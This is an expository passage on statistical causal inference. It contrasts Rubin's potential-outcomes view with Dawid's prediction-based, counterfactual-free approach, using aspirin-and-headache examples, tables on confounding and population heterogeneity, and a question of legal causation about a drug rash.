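In the American statistician Donald Rubin's approach, as Dawid describes it in the slides for *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is* (2020), each person has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment. The study records the outcome under the treatment the person received, and Rubin treats the other as missing data. Gelman told Egidi that Rubin used to regard all statistical inference as a missing-data problem, with parameters among the missing data.

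The surveyor could have read the missing meters, but nobody can both take and not take aspirin for the same headache. Although either outcome is potentially observable before the choice, the two can never be observed together, so aspirin's effect on one person fails Geisser's test.

A trial that observes each person either with or without treatment cannot show how the two outcomes are paired within people. Suppose that headaches last 30 or 60 minutes, equally often, with aspirin, and 60 or 120 minutes without it. Aspirin saves 45 minutes on average however the outcomes are paired, but the average ratio of the duration with aspirin to the duration without it depends on the pairing. If aspirin halves every headache, the ratio is always 0.5. If the 30-minute headaches would have lasted 120 minutes without aspirin and the 60-minute ones would still have lasted 60, the average ratio is 0.625.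 No trial of this kind, however large, can distinguish these two cases.

Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argued that such pairs are unnecessary for judging the likely effects of a treatment, and potentially misleading. His alternative needs only two predictive distributions for one future outcome. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, develops it with the same headache example. The sufferer forecasts how long the headache will last if he takes aspirin, using data from people who took it and whom he regards as exchangeable with himself, and makes a second forecast from people who did not. He then chooses the option with the smaller expected loss. Whichever he chooses, he can compare the outcome with his forecast.

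On this account a causal effect is a comparison of two predictions, and the average effect is one summary of it. The predictions depend on the comparison group. A headache sufferer could use his own past headaches instead of other people's, and might get a different and more relevant answer. Dawid does not think there is an objective distribution to discover.

Both predictions are about what will happen if the sufferer acts, which is not the same as what usually happens to people who act that way. Suppose that people chose for themselves whether to take aspirin, and that severe headaches made up 80% of the headaches treated with aspirin and 20% of the others.

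| Minutes the headache lasts | Mild | Severe | Average among people who chose this | Average if everybody did this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 20 | 80 | 68 | 50 |
| No aspirin | 30 | 120 | 48 | 75 |

The last column assumes equal numbers of mild and severe headaches. Somebody forecasting strangers' headaches should use the third column, and will correctly expect longer ones among those who took aspirin. A person deciding whether to take it needs the last column or, better, the column for his own kind of headache. Getting from the third column to the last requires assuming that a headache of given severity responds the same way whether the person chose the aspirin or somebody else imposed it. Dawid writes this assumption into the model, with a label for who makes the choice. This is a problem of transport, like the repeated doses, and records of people who chose for themselves can't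 show whether the assumption holds. A randomised trial avoids the problem for people like those in the trial, because severity no longer influences who gets the aspirin.

### Did the aspirin do it?

Some people want more than one prediction with treatment and one without. Suppose that in a very large trial, headaches go away within an hour for 70% of those who take aspirin and 50% of those who don't. At least two quite different populations would give this result.

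| | Better either way | Better only with aspirin | Better only without aspirin | Better neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Second population | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

On Dawid's account, the difference does not affect the choice, because aspirin raises the chance of relief from 50% to 70% in both populations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators have proposed that treatment decisions should also consider what would have happened otherwise. For example, a doctor might regard harming a patient as twice as bad as failing to help one. She would then prescribe aspirin in the first population, where it helps 20% and harms nobody, but not in the second, where it helps 50% and harms 30%.

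Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". The example partly supports them, because the doctor's refusal would leave more people with headaches, and she can't learn from the trial which population she is treating. Still, her rule reflects a widespread conviction that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The two sides disagree about whether a loss may depend on something that did not happen, which can't be settled with data. The debate continues in works such as *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025).

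For headaches, the doctor could learn more by giving the same patient aspirin on some occasions and not on others. A predictivist can describe everything the doctor would learn as forecasts for that patient's later headaches. The doctor can't vary treatment in this way when the disease is fatal.

The last of Egidi's readers to reply could think of only one question that prediction can't answer, and it is about the past. Suppose that 70% of people who take a certain drug develop a rash, against 50% of those who don't. A man who took the drug and got a rash sues the manufacturer, and the court must decide whether the drug caused it. If "better" in the table now means "gets a rash", then in the first population the drug caused the rash in 20 of every 70 people who took it and got one, or 29%. In the second population it did so in 50 of every 70, or 71%.

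A court that asks whether the drug was more likely than not to blame would therefore reach opposite verdicts. De Finetti would say that the question has no probability to find because nobody can settle a bet on it, but the judge still has to rule. A larger trial would not narrow the range from 29% to 71%, which already assumes that the trial has measured the 70% and the 50% exactly.
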